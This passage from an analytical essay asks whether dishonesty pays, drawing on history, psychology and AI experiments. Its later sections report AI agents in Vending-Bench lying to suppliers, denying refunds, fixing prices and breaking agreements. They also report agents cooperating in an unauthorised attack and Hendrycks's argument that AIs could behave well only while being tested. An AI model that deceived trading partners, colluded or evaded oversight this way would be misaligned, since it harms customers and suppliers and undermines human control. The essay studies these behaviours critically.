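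The merchants who had lost nothing also had a selfish reason to avoid an agent who cheated. An agent expecting years of commissions from many merchants has a lot to lose by stealing from one of them. Once the others have dropped him, he has much less to lose, so anyone who hires him must either pay him more or expect him to steal again. On this account, the merchants could punish him without sacrificing anything, unlike the students in Zurich.

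Historians dispute how much of this happened. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012), argue that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and that the merchants often used the courts. Greif has defended his reading. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders' reputations mattered, but courts also helped enforce their agreements.

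### Rules on a pirate ship

In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson describes how early eighteenth-century pirate crews governed themselves without a judge. They elected their captains and could depose them. They also elected a quartermaster, who shared out food and plunder so that the captain couldn't take more than his share. Many crews wrote down their rules and made every new member agree to them. Under the rules of Bartholomew Roberts's crew, the captain and quartermaster each received two shares of the plunder and an ordinary man received one. The punishment for cheating the company of even a dollar was marooning.

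Leeson argues that pirates needed strict rules because no court would help one thief recover money from another. The rules were also easy to enforce on a ship, where dozens of armed men lived close together for months, saw most of what their shipmates did, and had nobody else to sail with.

Pirate crews satisfied nearly every premise of the selection argument. They could detect a cheat, they had the means and the will to punish him, and he needed them. As a result, pirates were fairly honest with each other, which made them better at armed robbery and more dangerous to merchant ships than a crew whose members stole from each other.

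### Whether selfish people get ahead at work

Most people are supervised less closely than pirates were, and many suspect that ruthless people get ahead. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues tested this in *People with disagreeable personalities* (2020), which followed former students of three American universities who had taken a personality test between 1999 and 2008. They use "disagreeable" for people who tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous, selfish and manipulative. In 2018, about 14 years after the test on average, 457 of the former students reported their rank at work, their power, and their control over subordinates.

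Disagreeable people had about as much power as everyone else. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreeableness went with only 0.045 standard deviations more power, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14. The figure for extraversion was 0.25. In a second study, of 214 people, the figure for disagreeableness was 0.02. The result was the same in combative and friendly offices.

Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained power by intimidating their coworkers but lost about as much by being less generous and helpful. Anderson said the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, although he thought disagreeable politicians might also have trouble keeping their allies (Medical Xpress, 2020).

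This result contradicts the belief that nastiness helps a career. It also counts against the selection argument, which implies that disagreeable people will do worse than others, because they didn't. But only about a third of the people contacted took part. Their personalities were much the same as those of the people who didn't, but people who had lost their careers through misconduct might have been less willing to answer questions about their rank. A disagreeable personality is also at best a rough sign of dishonesty, since dishonest people can be pleasant.

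Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner compared the personalities of 101 hedge fund managers with their funds' returns from 2005 to 2015, a measure of success that doesn't depend on what the managers say about themselves. They judged personality from videos of interviews, according to the British Psychological Society. Fortune (2017) reported that the average return was 7.27 per cent a year, and that funds run by managers who scored high for psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points less. Over ten years, $100 would grow to about $202 with an average manager and about $186 with a more psychopathic one.

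That is a loss for the clients, but not necessarily for the manager. Hedge funds charge fees whether or not they beat their rivals, and a persuasive manager can attract a lot of money with mediocre results. The sample also includes only people who had already become hedge fund managers. If some get the job through skill and others through ruthless charm, the charming ones will be worse investors on average, even if ruthlessness and investing skill are unrelated in the general population.

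Ten Brinke says that such people can "talk the talk, but not walk the walk". The Financial Advisor article that quotes her also mentions earlier research in which psychopaths were often promoted quickly in large organisations, although their work could fall short. But her team's study of US senators found that those who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy attracted fewer co-sponsors for their bills (Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 2017).

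### Different dark traits, different careers

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency toward cold-blooded manipulation). Treating them as a single trait hides differences in how they relate to career success. Daniel Spurk, Anita Keller and Andreas Hirschi surveyed 793 German employees early in their careers for *Do Bad Guys Get Ahead or Fall Behind?* (2016). Narcissists had higher salaries, and Machiavellians were more likely to be in charge of others and were more satisfied with their careers. People high in psychopathy did worse on all three measures.

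More recent work also finds advantages, mainly for narcissists. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on organisations, reports that narcissism can help people's careers and make them more innovative in supportive conditions. *Manifestations of dark personality traits in work contexts*, a comparison of workers in Spain and Chile, reports that narcissists tend to emerge as leaders but aren't necessarily effective ones. A narcissist who becomes a leader and does the job badly has still succeeded by his own standards, though perhaps without benefiting his employer.

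The pattern may have more to do with self-control than with ethics. *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace*, a systematic review, finds that Machiavellians tend to score lower on conscientiousness and empathy, and psychopathy is well known for impulsiveness. Someone who insults clients on impulse and misses deadlines may fail for reasons that have little to do with dishonesty. Callousness often comes with such faults in people, but it might not in a machine, and an agent that is patient, hard-working and callous is the most serious problem for the selection argument.

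### The cheats nobody has caught

All of this research tends to miss successful cheats. Anderson and colleagues quote a journalist's joke that readers of Steve Jobs's biography will decide to be even nastier in the hope of similar success. Those readers don't see the many unpleasant founders whose companies failed, because people rarely write biographies of them. Court records have the opposite bias, because they include only the cheats who were caught. Hall relies on this sort of evidence when he remarks that almost all career criminals are poor. He may be right about burglars, but the statistics leave out criminals who get rich without being convicted.

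Even the hedge fund study, which used objective returns, would miss frauds that had not yet been discovered. Bernard Madoff reported steady but fictitious profits to his clients for many years before his scheme collapsed in 2008. A researcher who compared personality with investment results in 2005 would have counted him as a success.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about one in ten large listed American companies is committing securities fraud in any given year. To estimate how much fraud goes undetected, they compared the frauds that came to light at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with those at other companies. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had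 strong reason to examine the old accounts closely.

A one-in-three chance of exposure might still deter someone with decades of honest profits to lose, if exposure ended those profits. The earlier formula assumed that a cheat who is caught never cooperates with anyone again, but a finance director who pays a fine, leaves with a pension and joins another board loses much less.

### Whether cleverer people cooperate more

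Hall thinks smarter people are more likely to understand that honesty is in their interest in the long run. The best experimental support comes from Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave volunteers a standard test of abstract reasoning, split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another.

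The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but as the session went on, cooperation became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap grew from small differences in how reliably people cooperated after their partner did. When the researchers formed groups by personality, more agreeable people cooperated more, but only for a while.

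When the experimenters lowered the chance of another round, the difference between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups disappeared. The higher-scoring players had evidently been cooperating because it benefited them, and they stopped when it benefited them less. This supports Hall's claim about foresight but counts against the competence argument, which says that intelligence should change what people want. It also fits the earlier suspicion that an agent with better judgement will be honest when honesty benefits it.

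For evidence outside the laboratory, Hall cites a strong negative correlation between IQ and crime. "Strong" is an exaggeration. Researchers commonly put the gap between offenders and other people at about eight points, roughly half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Poverty, bad schools and head injuries can all lower test scores and make crime more likely. People who do well at school also have better legal ways to make money, which gives them a reason to avoid crime that doesn't require much moral insight.

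Cleverer offenders may also avoid arrest, but this alone doesn't explain the IQ gap between offenders and others, at least for the kinds of offence that 13-year-olds commit. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva's *IQ and Delinquency* (1988) compared New Zealand teenagers who had police records with others who admitted to offences but had never come to the attention of the police. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored below teenagers who reported little delinquency. The study provides little evidence about insider dealing or false accounting, because few people of low measured ability ever reach the positions those crimes require.

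### The scientists who rejected Hitler

Dung discusses more evidence for a link between intellect and ethics, which he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, while a large part of the population went along with him. Dung names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

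The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish wives or husbands. The government dismissed most Jewish professors from April 1933, and people don't need exceptional intelligence to oppose a government that is persecuting them. A fairer test would look only at scientists who could have stayed safely. Erwin Schrödinger, who wasn't Jewish, left Berlin that year, but Max Planck, Otto Hahn and Heisenberg stayed in Germany. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, supported Hitler before he came to power and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics.

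The Nazi regime also had many educated men below its top leaders. In January 1942, fifteen officials met in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates. They were able administrators, which helped the regime kill more people.

Aaronson's example may still have some merit. Scientists who were used to checking claims may have found Nazi racial theory harder to believe than their neighbours did, and someone who rejects a false belief about Jews also loses one excuse for persecuting them. Intelligence could improve conduct in this way wherever bad conduct depends on a factual mistake, but it wouldn't change how someone behaved if they had the facts right and didn't care.

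### When cheating doesn't pay

People cheat less when they expect to deal with each other again. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, keeping the same groups together doubled contributions even when players couldn't punish each other. Proto and colleagues found that the most intelligent players cooperated less when they expected fewer future rounds. An approaching deadline disrupted even groups that had worked well together for 49 rounds.

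To punish cheaters, people also need to know what others have done. The Maghribi merchants learned this from letters, and pirates could watch one another. When experimenters gave players of the public goods game unreliable reports of each other's contributions, punishment of the usual strength raised contributions a little but lowered average earnings, and players kept punishing until the end of the game. With accurate reports and stronger penalties, groups soon reached almost full cooperation and rarely had to punish anyone.

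Someone must then be willing to act on the information, which is more likely when they have little to lose. A merchant who switched to a different agent gave up very little. But a junior employee who reports her manager may lose her job, and in Athens or Riyadh a player who punished a free rider could expect retaliation in the next round. Police and courts help by spreading the burden of punishing over everyone and by making revenge harder. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this is why informal sanctions seem to work better in countries where formal ones also work.

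Finally, the victim needs someone else to deal with. Hall's advice to leave cheaters behind and deal with other honest creatures is good in a town with six builders, but it doesn't help a tenant whose landlord owns every house within reach of her job. Pirates couldn't leave their ship in mid-ocean, which may be why they took such trouble to make sure they could replace their captain.

Where these conditions are missing, cheating can go on for generations and harm everyone else. Hall cites World Bank figures from 2006, which put average wealth at about $439,000 a person in rich countries and $7,500 in poor ones. About 80 per cent of the wealth in rich countries was intangible, and Hall says roughly half of that was the value of institutions such as the rule of law. Wealth also pays for good courts, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from honesty. The figures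 are also averages, so they don't rule out individual cheaters getting rich. A minister who takes bribes for thirty years makes his country poorer but may still become one of the richest people in it.

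## How AI agents behave in games, markets and deployment

Dishonest AI agents are easier to remove than corrupt ministers, at least for now. Customers can stop using an agent that misbehaves, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it. So whether AI agents become more ethical depends partly on what customers and developers reward and how well they can tell what an agent is doing.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

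The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to reward bad conduct. Natural selection can happen without genes, wherever individuals vary, each generation resembles the last, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and people copy what works.

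Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to do better and spread, as well as agents that seem more useful than they are or become so entangled in a company's work that nobody dares to switch them off.

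The extra options are an advantage only while they stay hidden, because suppliers who could read both agents' instructions would prefer to deal with the first agent. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to mean any behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. He says an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, so an honest bookkeeping program that replaces a clerk could count as selfish. AIs could therefore become selfish in his sense without becoming more inclined to lie or steal.

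Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind it would make AIs help people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and humans may have little to offer AIs that do everything better. A gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related. But *r* is zero between a human and an AI, so kinship wouldn't lead AIs to help people. Competition between groups can favour members who make sacrifices for their group, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans who no longer contributed.

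These mechanisms might work well among AIs. Two copies of one program have the maximum relatedness (*r* = 1), so a disposition to help other copies would spread whenever the help benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. Hendrycks compares this to chimpanzees, which are often kind to members of their own troop and vicious to outsiders.

Punishment also has limits. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because many offenders behave well when they might be caught. Hendrycks expects a capable AI to behave well during testing in the same way, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when their software recognised a test. He puts more hope in building AIs with something like a conscience, in regulation, and in coalitions of AIs and humans that would restrain any AI seeking too much power.

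### What buyers and developers select for

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI development to animal domestication. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and have often chosen gentle ones. If developers and customers choose AIs for being obedient and harmless, even fierce competition between companies needn't produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

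Two of Hendrycks's own examples support them. He describes how people abandoned the browser Internet Explorer after it became known as slow, unstable and insecure. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over 20 years, under a regulator that must approve aircraft designs before anyone uses them.

Suppose an unscrupulous agent earns 10 per cent more than an honest one, and companies run more copies of an agent in proportion to what it earns. If customers catch and drop a share *q* of the unscrupulous copies each year, the unscrupulous share of all copies shrinks when 1.1(1 − *q*) is less than 1, or when *q* is above about 9 per cent.

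Catching 9 per cent may be easier with AIs than with people, because identical copies share a reputation. An accountant who embezzles money tells his employer little about other accountants, but if one copy of an AI does it, everyone has reason to worry about the rest. If each of 100,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is more than 99.99 per cent. This should make large-scale dishonesty by a widely used AI very risky, provided that customers hear about the exposure and can switch to another AI.

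Breeders can't count on getting traits they don't select for. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers' choices may likewise fail to make AI agents honest. Users can easily tell when a browser is slow, but they may not notice when an agent lies well, and they may not mind if it lies to somebody else. A shopkeeper wants her purchasing agent to be honest with her, but she makes more money if it deceives her suppliers. Her suppliers have to rely on the law, their own judgement, or an AI developer that cares about people who aren't its customers.

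### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that most of the language models tested behaved worse when they thought harder, the opposite of what we might expect if competence brought ethics. The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering.

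In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or put them into a project that doubled them and split the total equally among the four. A player who contributed got back only 50 points from that contribution. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players could keep 100 points or give the other 200. Each model played each game 100 times, and the table shows how often it cooperated.

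| Models (ordinary, reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 (OpenAI) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| V3, R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

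GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent when it had to reason in 15 steps before choosing.

These games had only one round, so selfish play had no later consequences. The instructions didn't tell the models to maximise their points, but many seem to have treated that as the goal. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so it seems to have started with a selfish goal rather than reasoned its way to one.

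Claude and DeepSeek's V3 didn't fit the trend. Claude cooperated nearly as often with reasoning as without it, while V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. Each developer's training methods probably had a large effect. The results are evidence against the idea that more reasoning automatically makes an agent more ethical, but they don't show that more reasoning must make an agent selfish.

The selection argument also depends on agents punishing cheats. In another of Li and Shirado's games, a model saw one player take points from another and could give up 6 points to take 30 from the culprit. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, while o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, punished every time, compared with 95 times for V3.

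### Free riders among AI agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models more time to learn the benefits of cooperating. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members. In the first group, an agent could also spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away.

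Each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if all had cooperated and 40 if all had free ridden. In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds spent free riding | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (ordinary) | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
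| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models, and Llama contributed slightly more than the average of 18.3 tokens in an earlier experiment with people. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, which doesn't fit the paper's title. At high effort it also earned less than it would have if no agent had contributed, probably because the agents lost so much to punishment. That result comes from a single run, so it may not mean much.

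The models' explanations suggest one possible reason for the difference. Llama wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. The claim about its own payoff is wrong within a single round, because in a group of seven a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it puts in. Llama also gave a more sensible reason, which was to influence how others would reward it. The reasoning model o1-mini correctly wrote that it would earn more by contributing nothing in a group without sanctions. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but if Llama contributed partly because it miscalculated its payoff, we should expect a better reasoner to contribute less.

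The intelligent students in Proto and colleagues' experiment also cared about their earnings, yet they learned to cooperate. They could see how the same partner responded from round to round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the agents' identities every round, so an agent couldn't build trust with anyone or single out a persistent cheat.

Greater ability can help in other settings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe GovSim, an earlier test in which agents shared a limited resource. Smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions. An agent that wants to preserve a fishery still has to work out how many fish it can safely catch.

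### Mixed groups and agents that copy success

Populations of AI agents will probably contain different models, so Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

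Which model spreads in a population like this depends on how people choose one to copy. Someone who looked only at the top earner in a mixed group would copy o1, while someone who compared whole groups would copy GPT-4o. Similarly, slime mould cheats beat the cooperators around them but do badly among other cheats.

Playing together also led GPT-4o to contribute less over time and o1 to contribute more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. The generous agents could respond to exploitation only by contributing less, which also hurt their generous partners. No agent could expel o1 or leave for another group, so the experiment doesn't test whether exploiters would end up excluded.

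Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes came closer to testing selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Agents took turns deciding how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. Before deciding, they could see some of what the partner had done earlier. The agents with the most resources at the end of each generation survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. Claude societies did better still when agents could punish each other, but societies of the other two models did not.

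GPT-4o was among the most generous models in Li and Shirado's single games but did worst here. A model's behaviour in one encounter is evidently a poor guide to what happens when agents copy the most successful strategies over many generations. Some societies became much more cooperative than others even with the same model, so small early differences may matter a lot.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards. More recent evidence comes from a simulated business, where agents have to earn money as well as decide whether to share it.

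### Whether dishonest vending machines made more money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An AI agent receives $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and answering customers. It is scored only on its final bank balance, and its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

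In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average when running a vending machine business, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. Inc. reported that the model falsely told a supplier that other distributors had offered much lower prices. Claude World, an unofficial site, says that the model got a 40 per cent discount from another supplier by falsely claiming to buy only from them. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model avoided paying refunds. In the Arena, it organised a price cartel.

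These lies may have contributed less to its success than they seem to have. By its own account, Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars over the year by not paying refunds, a small part of its profit of about $7,500. Lower prices from suppliers were probably worth more, but an honest negotiator might have got some of those discounts too. The best way to measure how much the lies helped would be to run the same model with and without permission to lie.

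Later results point in different directions.

| Test | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.7, Arena, April 2026 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, while GPT-5.5 reportedly used clean tactics | GPT-5.5 won |
| Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7, each running alone, May 2026 | Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, unlike Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 did much worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, Arena, July 2026 | Sol broke 2 agreements, Opus 5 broke 11 and Kimi K3 broke 1 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 |

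GPT-5.5's win is the clearest case of a more honest agent beating a dishonest one. However, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes its description of the win from Sam Altman, who runs the company that made GPT-5.5.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes failures that have little to do with honesty, so Opus 4.8's poor results are weak evidence that honesty reduces profit. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless membership upgrade. It often left its vending machine nearly empty, and it kept its Coke well above competitors' prices even after sales stopped. It did much better with less reasoning, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning made it run out of working memory and forget things.

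It did not behave entirely ethically either, because it sometimes fixed prices. In one run, it first wrote "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?", then concluded that the simulation allowed it and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When it refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down a similar deal because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

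Opus 4.8's restraint therefore looks like instrumental cooperation, and would probably have disappeared if the model had been sure nobody could report it. This improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next model it tested, lied to a supplier about a rival's prices and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. It was the only model to propose price fixing in an Arena run against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These results suggest that Anthropic doesn't reliably produce honest models, though it may well be selecting for honesty.

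### A cartel that lasted until someone undercut it

In the July contest, the agents all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026).

Andon Labs says that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so sellers have a reason to undercut each other. If three sellers charged $2.15 and shared the customers equally, each would make an average of about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller charging $2.14 could take nearly all the customers and make 64 cents on each, almost tripling its profit, as long as its stock lasted.

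Sol broke its word, but it had conspired to overcharge customers, and they paid slightly less because it broke the deal. Counting broken agreements is therefore a poor way to measure how ethical an agent is, because an agent that kept such a deal would score better than one that broke it.

The contest is also weak evidence about whether breaking agreements is profitable. Opus 5 broke more agreements than Sol and earned slightly less, while Kimi K3 broke the fewest and earned less than half as much as either. With one run of three very different models, we can't separate the effect of their honesty from that of their skill. Some reports overstated Opus 5's success. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both give an average balance of about $11,182 as its result in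 the competitive test. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 earned that amount in the single-player version and came second to Sol in the Arena.

### What the simulation leaves out

Vending-Bench omits some risks that real vending companies face. In the simulation, a supplier who discovers a lie can't sue, a customer who is refused a refund doesn't tell her colleagues to buy their drinks elsewhere, and no reputation lasts beyond the year. The Arena lets agents report each other for unfair behaviour, but that is a weak substitute for a competition authority that can fine a cartel. The simulated year also has a known end, as the matches in Axelrod's first tournament did, so a selfish agent has little reason to refund a customer in the final weeks.

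The agents also often know they are in a simulation. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 could use this to excuse its conduct, since nobody would be hurt. People who bluff at poker aren't necessarily dishonest in business, so we shouldn't assume that an agent would treat real suppliers as it treats simulated ones. But an agent that lies whenever it thinks it is in a simulation could do harm if it mistook a real business for a simulation.

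Real shops provide some evidence, but much less. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by six language models, which had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. The company monitored the models for deception, scamming customers and job performance. In a joint project with Andon Labs, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, and later replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop became more successful, and Claude became much better at doing business in good faith.

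This fits the view that competence and good conduct improve together. But Anthropic also gave Claude better tools and clearer instructions, so we can't credit the improvement to the newer models alone. The manager of a shop that real people visit every day also has reasons to treat them well that the manager of a simulated shop doesn't.

### Whether more capable systems will learn to cooperate

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers shouldn't expect AI systems to become cooperative as their capabilities grow. They blame the way developers usually train and test AI. A system learns from past data and practises on tasks that don't react to it, such as maths problems, whereas rivals, customers and regulators change their behaviour in response to an AI.

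The argument uses a standard model of decision-making, in which a function *P* gives the probability of each next state of the world after an action. *P* is usually fixed. But once people and other AIs respond to the system's policy, π, the probabilities depend on that policy and become *P*<sub>π</sub>, so a system that did well under *P* may now do badly.

In one hypothetical scenario, AI booking agents in San Francisco make false restaurant reservations to improve their users' chances of getting a table. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand seems high. Although every program does what its designers asked, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

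Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of exploitation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster others change their behaviour and destroy that pattern. This is weaker support for the selection argument than it seems, because the harm falls on others besides the exploiter, such as honest diners who lose their tables. The reaction can also leave everyone in a worse arrangement that is hard to escape, particularly if AIs adapt in days while laws take years to change.

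Their conclusion is about how people train AI, so it doesn't rule out a cooperative superintelligence. They recommend testing systems among others that adapt to them, and designing institutions along with the AI. They also describe an extreme case in which an AI can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own arrival. It seems odd that something so intelligent would have this one gap in its predictions. If a superintelligence could foresee how others would react and plan around them, exploiting them might not be self-defeating.

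Training among adaptive agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since it could teach an AI to keep exploiting others as they adapt. Trivedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which pricing algorithms that learned by competing with each other came to cooperate at customers' expense. They charged more than competitive prices without ever communicating.

### Cooperation in an attack, and a model kept from release

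AI agents can cooperate to do much worse things than overcharge for drinks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had worked together in an unauthorised attack. Their ability to cooperate made them more dangerous to everyone else, as it did with the pirates.

Humans can still exclude an AI they don't trust. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This is the sort of selection that Boudry and Friederich describe, and it doesn't require customers to discover the problem. It also gives other developers a commercial reason to make their models trustworthy, because unreleased models earn no revenue.

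But tests like these filter out only the misconduct that testers can detect. A model that behaved well only during the tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, could still have reached the public. And OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because it still controlled that decision, and it might not with a much more powerful system.

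## Unequal power, and who is owed cooperation

A developer can shelve an AI it doesn't trust only while the developer is the stronger party. In *Of Justice*, Hume considered what the stronger party owes the weaker one. He imagined rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment, out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures would have no property, because they would have to give up anything people wanted.

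Hume used "justice" mainly to mean respect for property and promises. He thought it was a virtue only because it is useful to society, so its rules lapse when they stop being useful. People with unlimited plenty would have no need of property, and the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them. Hume thought rules protecting creatures too weak to resist their masters would be useless too, because the masters would suffer no inconvenience without them. But the rules would be extremely useful to the creatures, who would have no way to insist on them.

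Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and says the missing condition is a rough equality of power. The creatures have minds. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status, but they don't take part in the conventions of justice or benefit from them. People living beside a superintelligence might be in the same position, with good arguments about their rights but no way to enforce them.

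Hume still expected compassion to restrain the masters, but he was writing about humans, and an AI might have no compassion. If Hume is right, the selection argument fails once one party can safely ignore the other, and the weaker party's safety then depends on what the stronger one cares about.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI kinder to people. It might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely unless designers worked for it.

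JoshuaFox's wiki entry gives Hume's reason for doubting that benevolence would stay useful to an AI. Benevolence serves an AI's other goals only while humans are roughly its equals in power, because a much more intelligent AI won't care about the rewards and punishments humans can deliver.

A lasting disposition could survive this change, just as Bostrom's trading program would still keep its promises. But people would need to be able to tell whether the disposition was genuine, and the AI would have to pass it on to its later versions.

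The wiki entry compares learning to value human welfare for its own sake to a moral shift Kant described, in which people come to value benevolence as more than a means. According to the entry, such a shift is unlikely in a powerful AI because agents usually have reason to keep their goals, though that reason is weaker for an AI whose training left it with confused goals.

In a talk, Fox used people's treatment of horses to illustrate how little the weak can expect from others' self-interest. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests a less gloomy view. He has a point, because people have passed laws against cruelty to horses though horses posed no threat to them. But those laws exist because some humans cared about animals and had enough influence over other humans to get them passed.

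Cannon also asked whether an AI could succeed at winning chess games or making money if it destroyed the conditions that make these things possible. An AI that killed everyone who accepted money could hardly be called rich. The argument works less well for another of his examples, curing cancer, because killing every patient would also eliminate cancer. It also gives an AI reason to preserve only as much of the world as its goal requires, and winning chess games requires far fewer than eight billion opponents.

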